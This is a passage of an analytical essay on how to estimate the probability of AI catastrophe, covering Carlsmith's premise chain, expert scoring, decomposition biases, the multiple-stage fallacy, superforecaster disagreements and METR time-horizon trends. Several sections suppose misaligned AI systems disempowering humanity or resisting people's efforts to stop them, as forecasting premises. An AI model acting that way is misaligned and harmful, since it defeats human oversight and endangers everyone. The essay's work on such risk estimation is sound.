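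The second question is close to one in the Cosmos Institute essay, whether evidence can correct the number. The essay gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who worked out from parish death records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have exposed the mistake. Similarly, hospital data would soon have contradicted an epidemiologist who, in early 2020, put the fatality rate of COVID infections at 10 percent instead of 1 percent. By contrast, a p(doom) of 30 percent is compatible with either outcome.

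On its own, that last complaint would also rule out weather forecasts, because a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow is compatible with both rain and no rain. Weather forecasters are accountable because they make thousands of forecasts, and it should rain after about 30 percent of their 30 percent forecasts. An input can therefore pass the second test if there are many similar cases, or if the reasoning behind it implies something that people can check sooner. The observation also has to come while the estimate is still useful. Seeing humanity permanently disempowered would settle whether Carlsmith's fifth premise is true, but it would come too late.

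The third question is about the method rather than any one number. A good track record can stand in for an explanation, so an input that fails the first test can still be acceptable if it passes this one. It is hard, though, to find cases that are similar enough and resolve soon enough. One workaround is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts and was used in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Researchers have tested it on real questions, such as the effects of COVID policies, and found it as good as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it works only if forecasters get closer to the truth when they try harder, which is doubtful where there is little evidence to find. Forecasters in the next tournament could also score well by staying near the published medians from the last one.

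### Scoring the experts

The most developed answer to the third question comes from Roger Cooke, a specialist in expert judgment at the Washington research institute Resources for the Future. His method, the Classical Model, treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi 2019). Before trusting experts on questions that nobody can answer, analysts test them on other questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to these test questions at the time, but the analysts already know them or will find out.

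Experts answer in ranges, and the analysts give them two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, measures how plausible it is that the expert's stated confidence is correct. Suppose an expert gives ranges for ten quantities and says she is 90 percent sure of each. If three of the true values fall outside her ranges, that may be bad luck, since an expert who was right 90 percent of the time would do that badly or worse about 7 percent of the time. If seven fall outside, that chance is about one in 110,000, and she is almost certainly overconfident. The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow distributions, because an expert could otherwise score well on accuracy just by giving enormous ranges. The analysts multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and an expert whose accuracy falls below a cutoff gets no weight.

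Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that used this method between 2006 and 2015, for clients such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Each study had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Although all of them had been chosen as experts, the best in a study had a statistical accuracy score that was on average (geometric mean) 890,000 times as high as the worst.

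Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies, but that comparison favors performance weighting because the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80 percent of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting then had about three-quarters of equal weighting's accuracy score but was twice as informative. It did better on the product of the two scores in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if there were no real difference between the methods. The NRC chose equal weights for NUREG-1150 because earlier research had found that they worked best. That still looks like a reasonable choice for an analyst who cares more about avoiding overconfidence than about narrow ranges.

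The test questions can also help with choices that otherwise look arbitrary, such as which of the three kinds of average to use. Many people combine experts by averaging the ends of their ranges. This is equivalent to taking a harmonic mean of their probability densities, and it tends to produce ranges that are too narrow. In 18 of the 33 studies, the results were so overconfident that a standard statistical test would reject them. So a judgment about how to combine experts' estimates can be wrong, and people can detect the error.

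The main limit of scoring experts on test questions is that analysts rarely find out whether the final answers were right, because they ask experts about quantities they can't observe. They have to assume that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the others, which is more plausible the more similar the questions are. Like other track records, test scores are also a weak check on very small probabilities, since an expert who answers 17 questions will almost never see an event happen that she gave a one in 1,000 chance.

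For the cyber models, analysts could write reasonable test questions, such as ones about ransomware figures due out next month. Questions about how AI systems will score on a benchmark next year might help choose forecasters for Carlsmith's premise on feasibility. It is much harder to write test questions for his fifth premise. Analysts could ask experts how governments responded to past wars, pandemics and financial crises, and give more weight to those who answered well. Someone would still have to judge whether experts who know how people dealt with those disasters are any better at predicting how people would deal with AI systems that were trying to stop them.

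## Does splitting a judgment into steps improve it?

Analysts who can't score experts on similar questions can still ask them easier ones. Most people would say they have no idea how many copies a new magazine about exotic animals would sell, but they are sure it's between 1,000 and 100 million. They can use what they know by estimating how many people keep exotic animals and what share of them would subscribe. A chain of premises lets people do the same when they estimate a probability.

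*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested whether splitting an estimate into steps improves it, using 280 people recruited through the University of Oregon's daily newspaper. The study used ten questions with answers from almanacs. Some participants guessed each answer directly, and others worked through smaller questions whose answers combine to give it. An error ratio shows how many times too high or too low an estimate is, so 1 is perfect and 10 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

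| Quantity | Correct answer | Error ratio, direct guess | Error ratio, split question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
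| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Splitting the question improved estimates of five of the six large numbers, though the gains for shoes and pants could be due to chance. It worsened estimates of three of the four small ones. For the large numbers, dividing one error ratio by the other gives a median improvement of about a factor of four. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain as roughly 20-fold because they subtracted the ratios instead.

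Their explanation is that people have no feel for very large numbers and can avoid them by splitting the question. They expected the same trouble with very small numbers, such as one in ten million, but did not test any. So there is some reason to think that splitting the question into steps would help someone whose direct guess about AI catastrophe is one in a million, but much less reason to think it would help someone torn between 5 and 30 percent.

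Splitting also works only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. In the question about Argentine immigrants they were not, since participants' estimates of each part were as spread out as their direct guesses about the whole. Carlsmith's premise about feasibility may well be easier to judge than the whole catastrophe, but his fifth premise, on whether a trillion dollars of damage would grow into total disempowerment, seems unlikely to be.

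Splitting a judgment also works better when the errors in the parts don't all go in the same direction. MacGregor and Armstrong note that two estimates that are each 20 percent too high give a product that is 44 percent too high. Suppose someone's credences in six premises are each off by a factor of 1.25. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.7. If all six credences are too low, the product is too low by a factor of 3.8. If that person's direct guesses are usually off by a factor of three, the product is likely to be more accurate in the first case and the direct guess in the second.

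Splitting the questions did little to reduce participants' overconfidence. Those who guessed directly thought, on average, that they had a 39 percent chance of being within 10 percent of the truth, but they were that close only 11 percent of the time. Those who split the questions expected 33 percent and were that close 9 percent of the time.

Splitting has a better record where each part has its own data. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum split series of annual figures, such as airline revenues and highway accidents, into parts before extrapolating them. This cut the forecast error by more than half for the nine series that at least partly met their conditions for splitting, and made little difference for the other three. The series covered between 16 and 56 years, whereas most of the premises about AI have no historical data.

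### Branches that people don't see

People are also bad at noticing what a diagram leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed students a fault tree for a car that won't start. It had six named branches, including battery, fuel and ignition problems, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw the tree with three of the named branches missing.

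Students who saw the full tree put about 8 failures in 100 under "other". In one of the shortened trees, the missing branches had held another 39, so "other" should have risen to about 47. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), the researchers' later account, reports that it only doubled. Students who saw this tree assigned roughly 30 of the missing failures to the branches they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures were less common overall.

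Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller mistakes of this type but still didn't fully correct for the missing branches.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations. People may not think of causes that aren't in front of them (availability), may be unsure which causes belong to which branch (ambiguity), or may trust whoever drew the tree to have listed the causes that matter (credibility). That trust would be sensible if the diagram came from a car manual, but nobody has a full list of the routes to AI catastrophe, so a reader who sees six premises has no reason to assume that the omitted routes are minor. Carlsmith's allowance of a percentage point or two for those routes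 is the same sort of judgment the mechanics got wrong. The experiment suggests that such an allowance will tend to be too small, though it can't show by how much.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that presenting one branch as two made it seem more important. The psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of this. In their theory, a person judging whether A or B is true compares the support for each, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems:

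judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People assign support to descriptions of events, and a more detailed description of the same event usually gets more support. Suppose "AI takes over" has a support of 2 and "AI does not take over" has 8. The judged probability of a takeover is its share of the total support, 20 percent. If someone then lists three ways it could happen (hacking, persuasion and economic pressure) and each has a support of 1.5, the judged probability rises to 4.5 / 12.5, or 36 percent, although the listener has learned nothing new. Listing ways to avoid a takeover would lower it again. Tversky and Koehler's experiments found both effects, and the inconsistency was smaller when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities.

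In these experiments any one branch is enough, whereas the premises in Carlsmith's chain must all be true. The worry about a chain like his is that splitting the judgment causes an error in the opposite direction.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, each 80 percent likely, gives 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so an outcome can look unlikely even when every step looks likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this arithmetic the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his account of the three errors behind it.

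The first mistake is failing to assume, at each step, that the earlier steps really happened. Yudkowsky's example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his existing opinion of Trump, when he should have imagined what he would think after watching Trump win all the earlier ones.

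Suppose a forecaster thinks a candidate has a 20 percent chance of being strong and an 80 percent chance of being weak. A strong candidate has a 90 percent chance of surviving each of six stages, and a weak one has a 40 percent chance. The chance of surviving the first stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50 percent. Using 50 percent for every stage gives a 1.6 percent chance of surviving all six. But a candidate who has survived five stages is very likely strong, so his chance of surviving the sixth is 87 percent. The correct chance of surviving all six is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or 11 percent. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know they should update on each earlier success don't update enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.

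The second error is to overlook other routes to the outcome. The third is to choose middling probabilities. If 98 percent were the right probability for each of the ten steps, their product would be 82 percent, but 98 percent can feel overconfident and 80 percent more modest. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more steps.

Carlsmith similarly warns that people using his method may not fully assume the earlier premises, may miss correlations between premises, and may avoid extreme numbers. He also points out that a direct guess can hide how many things have to be true at once. Someone who says there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by Carlsmith's route is committed to six premises whose probabilities average about 76 percent, and she may find on reading them that she doesn't believe that.

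A post by Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that he did use conditional probabilities and said so in a footnote. He also considered other routes, such as reviving the body physically, which he gave less than a 0.1 percent chance. He says he was not a motivated skeptic either, since he had hoped for a number high enough to make him sign up. He concedes that it is very hard to imagine having really seen the earlier steps happen, and calls this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. His first version also listed so many kinds of "other" failure that together they came to 75 percent, as Tversky and Koehler's theory would predict.

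Kaufman still thinks the method beats guessing. His evidence is that companies routinely estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and do much better than by guessing the overall share. That seems right, but a company can count how many visitors complete each step.

### When survival is the chain

Soares and Lifland prefer to start from what has to go right for humanity to survive advanced AI. If survival takes ten steps with a probability of 80 percent each, the chance of survival is 11 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 89 percent. Someone who accepted both this list and a similar ten-step list for catastrophe would give each outcome 11 percent, so the two probabilities would add up to 22 percent instead of 100.

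Like Soares, Lifland stresses the number of developers who could build dangerous systems. If 20 developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of deploying one that disempowers humanity, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. A reader asked about "some deployed systems" may picture one company and miss this. Carlsmith agrees that humanity needs to reach a state in which no developer deploys a system that disempowers it. But he thinks that estimating the chance of a good future in general would cover too much else, including human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI.

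Arguments that catastrophe has many routes can go wrong in the same way as arguments that chain many steps together. Ten independent routes at 5 percent each give a 40 percent chance that at least one leads to catastrophe. If the right figure for each is 1 percent, the total is under 10 percent, and people may be as reluctant to give an estimate of 1 percent as one of 99 percent. The routes are also unlikely to be independent. If the same institutions would block most of them, the total is lower than this calculation gives.

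### An argument in five stages

This dispute came up again when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He reached a 2.6 percent chance of extinction from misaligned AI in five stages:

| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone builds artificial superintelligence | 90% |
| Ordinary training does not align it | 30% |
| Better alignment methods do not fix this | 30% |
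| People do not shut it down after near misses | 40% |
| It is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but denied committing it, because he had explicitly assumed that the earlier stages had failed. In Silver's case, he argued, Trump would very likely pass the rest after passing the first three stages. But misaligned AI with no warning shots still seemed to him far from guaranteed to kill everyone.

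Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky also work, replied that people can say they have conditioned on the earlier stages without having done so. He objected most to a passage in which the blogger takes "the outside view on each step", which means starting from general uncertainty instead of the details of the case. He parodied this with a chain in which humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. Someone who knows nothing special about 2093 might think a 99 percent chance of survival is reasonable for that year, and for every other year. Multiplied together, those figures imply a 63 percent chance that everyone dies.

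Harms also listed routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out. A single rogue system might hold humanity hostage even if most systems were aligned, and people might gradually lose control by competing with AI. The blogger had considered misuse separately and put it at 8 percent, three times his figure for misalignment. Harms also objected that the first stage counts a worldwide ban as a reason for optimism, because a ban becomes less likely if people expect one and stop worrying.

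The third stage seems the weakest to me. Its 30 percent estimate has to apply to a world where ordinary training has already failed, which would be evidence that alignment is hard. Raising the estimate to 60 percent to account for this would double the total, to about 5 percent. Harms thinks the blogger is too optimistic about several stages, but this correction only assumes a stronger link between two stages and doesn't require pessimism about any of them.

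### What reviewers and superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy's twelve invited reviewers gave totals from 0.00002 percent, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77 percent, by Soares. Thorstad gave 0.1 percent to the difficulty of alignment and 0.5 percent to disempowerment, so at least one reviewer was willing to use extreme numbers.

Nine reviewers gave a figure for every premise, and for eight of them the overall estimate is close to the product of those figures. The chain may have matched what they already believed, or they may have just reported the product. The exception is the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose premises multiply to 44 percent but whose overall estimate was 65 percent. He was one of two reviewers who raised the multiple-stage fallacy.

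The reviewers' answers to different steps are also correlated. The five who put the probability that alignment is difficult above 60 percent gave disempowerment an average of 76 percent, while the five who put it at 50 percent or less gave an average of 35 percent. A general outlook, perhaps on how well institutions cope with new dangers, seems to influence several of a reviewer's answers. If that outlook is wrong, the errors will be in the same direction and will not cancel.

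In 2023, Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters the same questions. They first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and could update their answers in May. Their median probability for all six premises together was about 1 percent, but their medians for the individual premises multiply to 0.2 percent.

Taking medians can produce a gap like the one between those totals even when everyone reasons well, so the gap may not be evidence for the fallacy. If three people give two premises 90 and 40 percent, 40 and 90 percent, and 40 and 40 percent, the median for each premise is 40 percent, and the product of the medians is 16 percent. Their own totals are 36, 36 and 16 percent, with a median of 36. The gap can also go the other way. Multiplying the invited reviewers' median answers gives about 9 percent, but the median of their own totals is just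 under 3 percent.

The superforecasters' answers also depended on the question. They gave an 80 percent chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly human-level AI, would arrive by then. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ but doubts that this justifies so large a gap. The superforecasters gave a 6 percent chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070.

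The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had already found superforecasters less worried than AI experts about extinction from AI, with median estimates of 0.38 and 3 percent. The two groups were closer on questions where they could use historical records. Their estimates for natural pandemics were 4 and 8 percent, and Scott Alexander notes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that both were reasonable readings of history. The groups also hardly differed on how AI systems would score on three benchmarks in 2030.

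The superforecasters' agreement with one another doesn't settle who is right. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried than most, wrote that the organizers had spread participants' efforts to persuade one another over 59 questions and that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and Astral Codex Ten cites a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. This counts against their judgment of AI progress, but it is only weak evidence about whether AI would kill everyone.

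### Finding the disagreement

The Good Judgment exercise is most useful for comparing the superforecasters with Carlsmith, premise by premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's figure divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Alignment is hard | 40% | 58% | 0.7 |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
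| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Disempowerment is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 25 |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, whose product is 42 percent on their figures and 21 percent on his, so their lower total does not reflect doubt about the technology. They were less worried about what misaligned systems would do once deployed and whether people could stop them. Carlsmith considers the last premise largely a matter of ethics and sees little reason to defer to forecasters on it. Without that premise, the two totals differ by a factor of about ten, and most of the difference comes from the disempowerment premise.

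The comparison did not produce agreement. Carlsmith read the superforecasters' arguments and lowered his confidence somewhat, but his view didn't change much. Still, both sides could see from it which evidence would matter. The gap comes mostly from the fifth premise, so better forecasts of AI progress would do little to close it, but evidence on how people respond to dangerous failures might help.

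Splitting a forecast into steps can show where people disagree, but only as precisely as the steps divide the question. After the tournament, the organizers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, and their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38 to 1 percent. That is still below the experts' 3 percent, so the dispute can't be only about the arrival of AGI. An Astral Codex Ten post suggests that many superforecasters may have doubted that AGI would lead to superintelligence, and McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement he saw was about how powerful AI would become this century. A step that covers only the arrival of AGI does not separate those doubts from optimism about alignment.

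Carlsmith's fifth premise has the same weakness. Some reviewers expected people to correct a failure fairly easily, and others expected governments to ignore warnings. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested making warning shots a separate variable. That would show whether reviewers disagree about how likely warnings are or about how people would respond to them, but it would add a seventh number for them to guess.

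## How much do measured trends say about when powerful AI will arrive?

Carlsmith's first two premises, that APS systems become feasible by 2070 and that there are strong incentives to build them, now have more data behind them than the other four. Researchers have tested AI systems on comparable tasks for several years, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how they use their own products.

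In 2021, Carlsmith had much less to go on. He cited three forecasts alongside his 65 percent for feasibility. A model by Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague, gave a probability of more than 65 percent for "transformative" AI by 2070, meaning AI that changes the world roughly as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave 54 percent to AI matching human intelligence by 2040. In a 2017 survey, the median expert put the chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 at more than 30 percent or more than 50 percent, depending on how the question was asked. For "full automation of labor" by the same year, the answers were 3 and 10 percent. The two outcomes are nearly the same, so the wording alone changed the answer several-fold. Carlsmith told readers not to give the numbers much weight.

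Using today's data to estimate the probability that APS systems will be feasible requires assuming that the measurements are sound, that the trend will continue, and that a system that does well on the tests is close to an APS system. The last assumption could be false even if the first two are true.

### Measuring ability in hours

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. METR explains its method on a page that it updates regularly, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI model then gets six tries at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

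P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is h, because the model succeeds half the time on tasks of length h. If β is 1, it succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter of that length.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which models usually finish several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average over such tasks, not its chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

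In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its task set, increasing it from 170 to 228 tasks. The table shows how many days the horizon took to double under the old and new sets.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

A horizon that doubles every 197 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. Much of the difference comes from which years are included, but the choice of tasks also matters. The new task set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent, which made the trend line steeper.

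METR publishes its data, so others can check its results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by a blogger called ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

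Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem with the same data. METR fits its curve on the assumption that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian let the data determine the relationship and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the models used to calculate the 89-day figure were still in the easier range, so their rate of progress is a poor guide to how fast later models will progress from tasks that take days to tasks that take months.

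The measurements are weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for forecasting. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. In February 2026, it gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

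The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. These should help with the ceiling, but they also change what METR is measuring, as the January revision did on a smaller scale.

### An index and a cause

Another measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI calculates by combining scores from many benchmarks. A point on the index has no natural meaning, so forecasters convert points into time horizons. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a rise of about five points has accompanied one doubling of the horizon at 80 percent reliability. At that rate, a rise of 15 points a year would imply a doubling every four months. This conversion is based on models METR has already measured, so applying it to stronger models assumes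 that the relationship still holds beyond what METR's tasks can measure.

Anthropic keeps a version of this index for its own models, including unreleased ones. METR spent 11 weeks examining it and other internal data, and published a report on November 5, 2026. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

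METR also estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and the estimate is right, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Unlike the 1.9, the 80 percent is a judgment by METR's staff about how much of the acceleration was left for AI to explain after they considered other causes. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted.

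Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't reproduce METR's judgment, but they can dispute it. Naam argues that much of the acceleration visible in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

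Computing power, which once looked like the steadiest of these trends, is still a major input but is now less closely tied to ability. Epoch AI found that OpenAI probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train the earlier GPT-4.5. A forecast based only on the size of training runs would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4.5 was the stronger model.

### Extending the line

The table below extends METR's trend from 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000.

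| Horizon doubles every | Reaches a working month | Reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 197 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The date also depends on the starting point. With a doubling time of 131 days, the trend reaches a time horizon of one working year in November 2027 if it starts from the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, and in March 2029 if it starts from the lower end.

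These differences matter a great deal to someone planning next year's safety work, but they hardly affect Carlsmith's first premise, because every date in the table is about 40 years before his deadline. His premise depends much more on whether the trend continues until it reaches APS systems. METR fits an exponential partly because it has seen no sign of slowing, but it points out that the early part of a curve that later levels off also looks exponential. If the trend is such a curve, small changes in the data would lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

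Cotra's 2020 model used the human brain to estimate how much computation powerful AI would need, and trends in machine learning to estimate when developers could afford it. This is closer to deduction than to extrapolating from test scores, but a rough calculation shows where it gets difficult. According to Carlsmith's report, the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If one signal through one synapse counts as one operation, and each synapse carries between 1 and 100 signals a second, the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second.

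That is a thousandfold range, but developers would cover it in five years if they increased the computation they use fourfold every year. The worse problem is the assumption that the brain's operations indicate how much computation an AI needs. An AI that learns less efficiently than the brain might need millions of times more, and a better design might need far less. Nobody in 2020 had an observation that could settle this, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor found such assumptions tenuous.

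The AI Futures Project, whose members include Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, starts from recent data instead. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. The main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that can do all the work of AI research. In November 2026, the group updated its forecasts using several ways of extrapolating METR's findings at Anthropic, and Lifland moved his median for the milestone from about 2030 to 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes the group as saying that METR's report was the biggest single influence.

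The same group gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Its forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and that gains from AI assistance will extend to work AI now does badly, especially choosing which research questions are worth pursuing.

So a three-year change in Lifland's median came largely from one report, and readers can't see the evidence that its authors considered most convincing. The change may still be sensible, since METR's staff saw the evidence and had not expected to find so much acceleration. But without that evidence, another analyst can't retrace the forecast. Thezvi read the same report, agreed that timelines should shorten, and still gave the superhuman researcher less than a 50 percent chance of arriving in 2027.

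### Forecasts that have come due

These forecasts at least resolve quickly, so we can check earlier ones. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) looked back at arguments he had found reasonably compelling for very fast progress in 2025. On that view, models might have reached an eight-hour horizon by August. METR's figure for GPT-5, released that month, was a little over two hours, and Greenblatt lengthened his timelines.

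Later forecasts erred in the other direction and underestimated progress. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR's estimate was close to 2. Kokotajlo had given about a 4 percent chance that benchmark trends would accelerate as they did.

In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast how long the longest measured horizon would be at the end of the year. It was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end, but she set her median at 24 because progress might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called the forecast much too conservative, since Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours with ten months to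 go.

Her forecast may never get a clear score, because 24 hours is above the 16-hour point where METR's original tasks stop being reliable. METR's new tasks could measure the year's best models, but on a somewhat different scale.

The forecasting record is short and has misses in both directions. Forecasters were often wrong about the pace of progress by roughly a factor of two within a year, even though they knew the data as well as anyone. That accuracy seems good enough to say that AI will probably be much better at well-defined software tasks in two years. The record gives little support to a probability that AI will take over research in a particular year, since nobody has made a series of such forecasts and had them scored.

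### Test tasks and real work

Kokotajlo's group says the acceleration METR found is five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario. Naam says the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by more than a hundredfold. Both could be right, because the group compares rates of progress, while Naam compares the scenario with work inside AI companies.

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can mark the answers. Its human testers know little about the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire. An experienced employee might need much less time. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks rarely involve working with other people, using a limited resource carefully, or facing consequences for mistakes. In METR's original 2025 study, no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of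 the tasks, and Witkin thinks that should have been the headline result. Those models are now well out of date, so the figure is weak evidence of what current systems can do, but models still do worse on messy work than on tidy work.

Naam used figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real research tasks. He found that AI was 80 percent reliable on the companies' own research tasks only when the tasks would take a person up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

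A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, real work would trail the benchmark by 22 months. That is short compared with the period Carlsmith's premise covers. But the lag stays constant only if performance on real work and on the benchmark improves at the same rate, and Naam finds that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If that continues, the gap will widen.

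The same OpenAI data look better at lower reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of research tasks that its agents finished alone rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. If an agent finishes a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks but is only 80 percent reliable at 16 minutes, its success rate falls very slowly as tasks get longer, so β in METR's formula would be small. Length apparently explains less of a task's difficulty in a real company than on a test.

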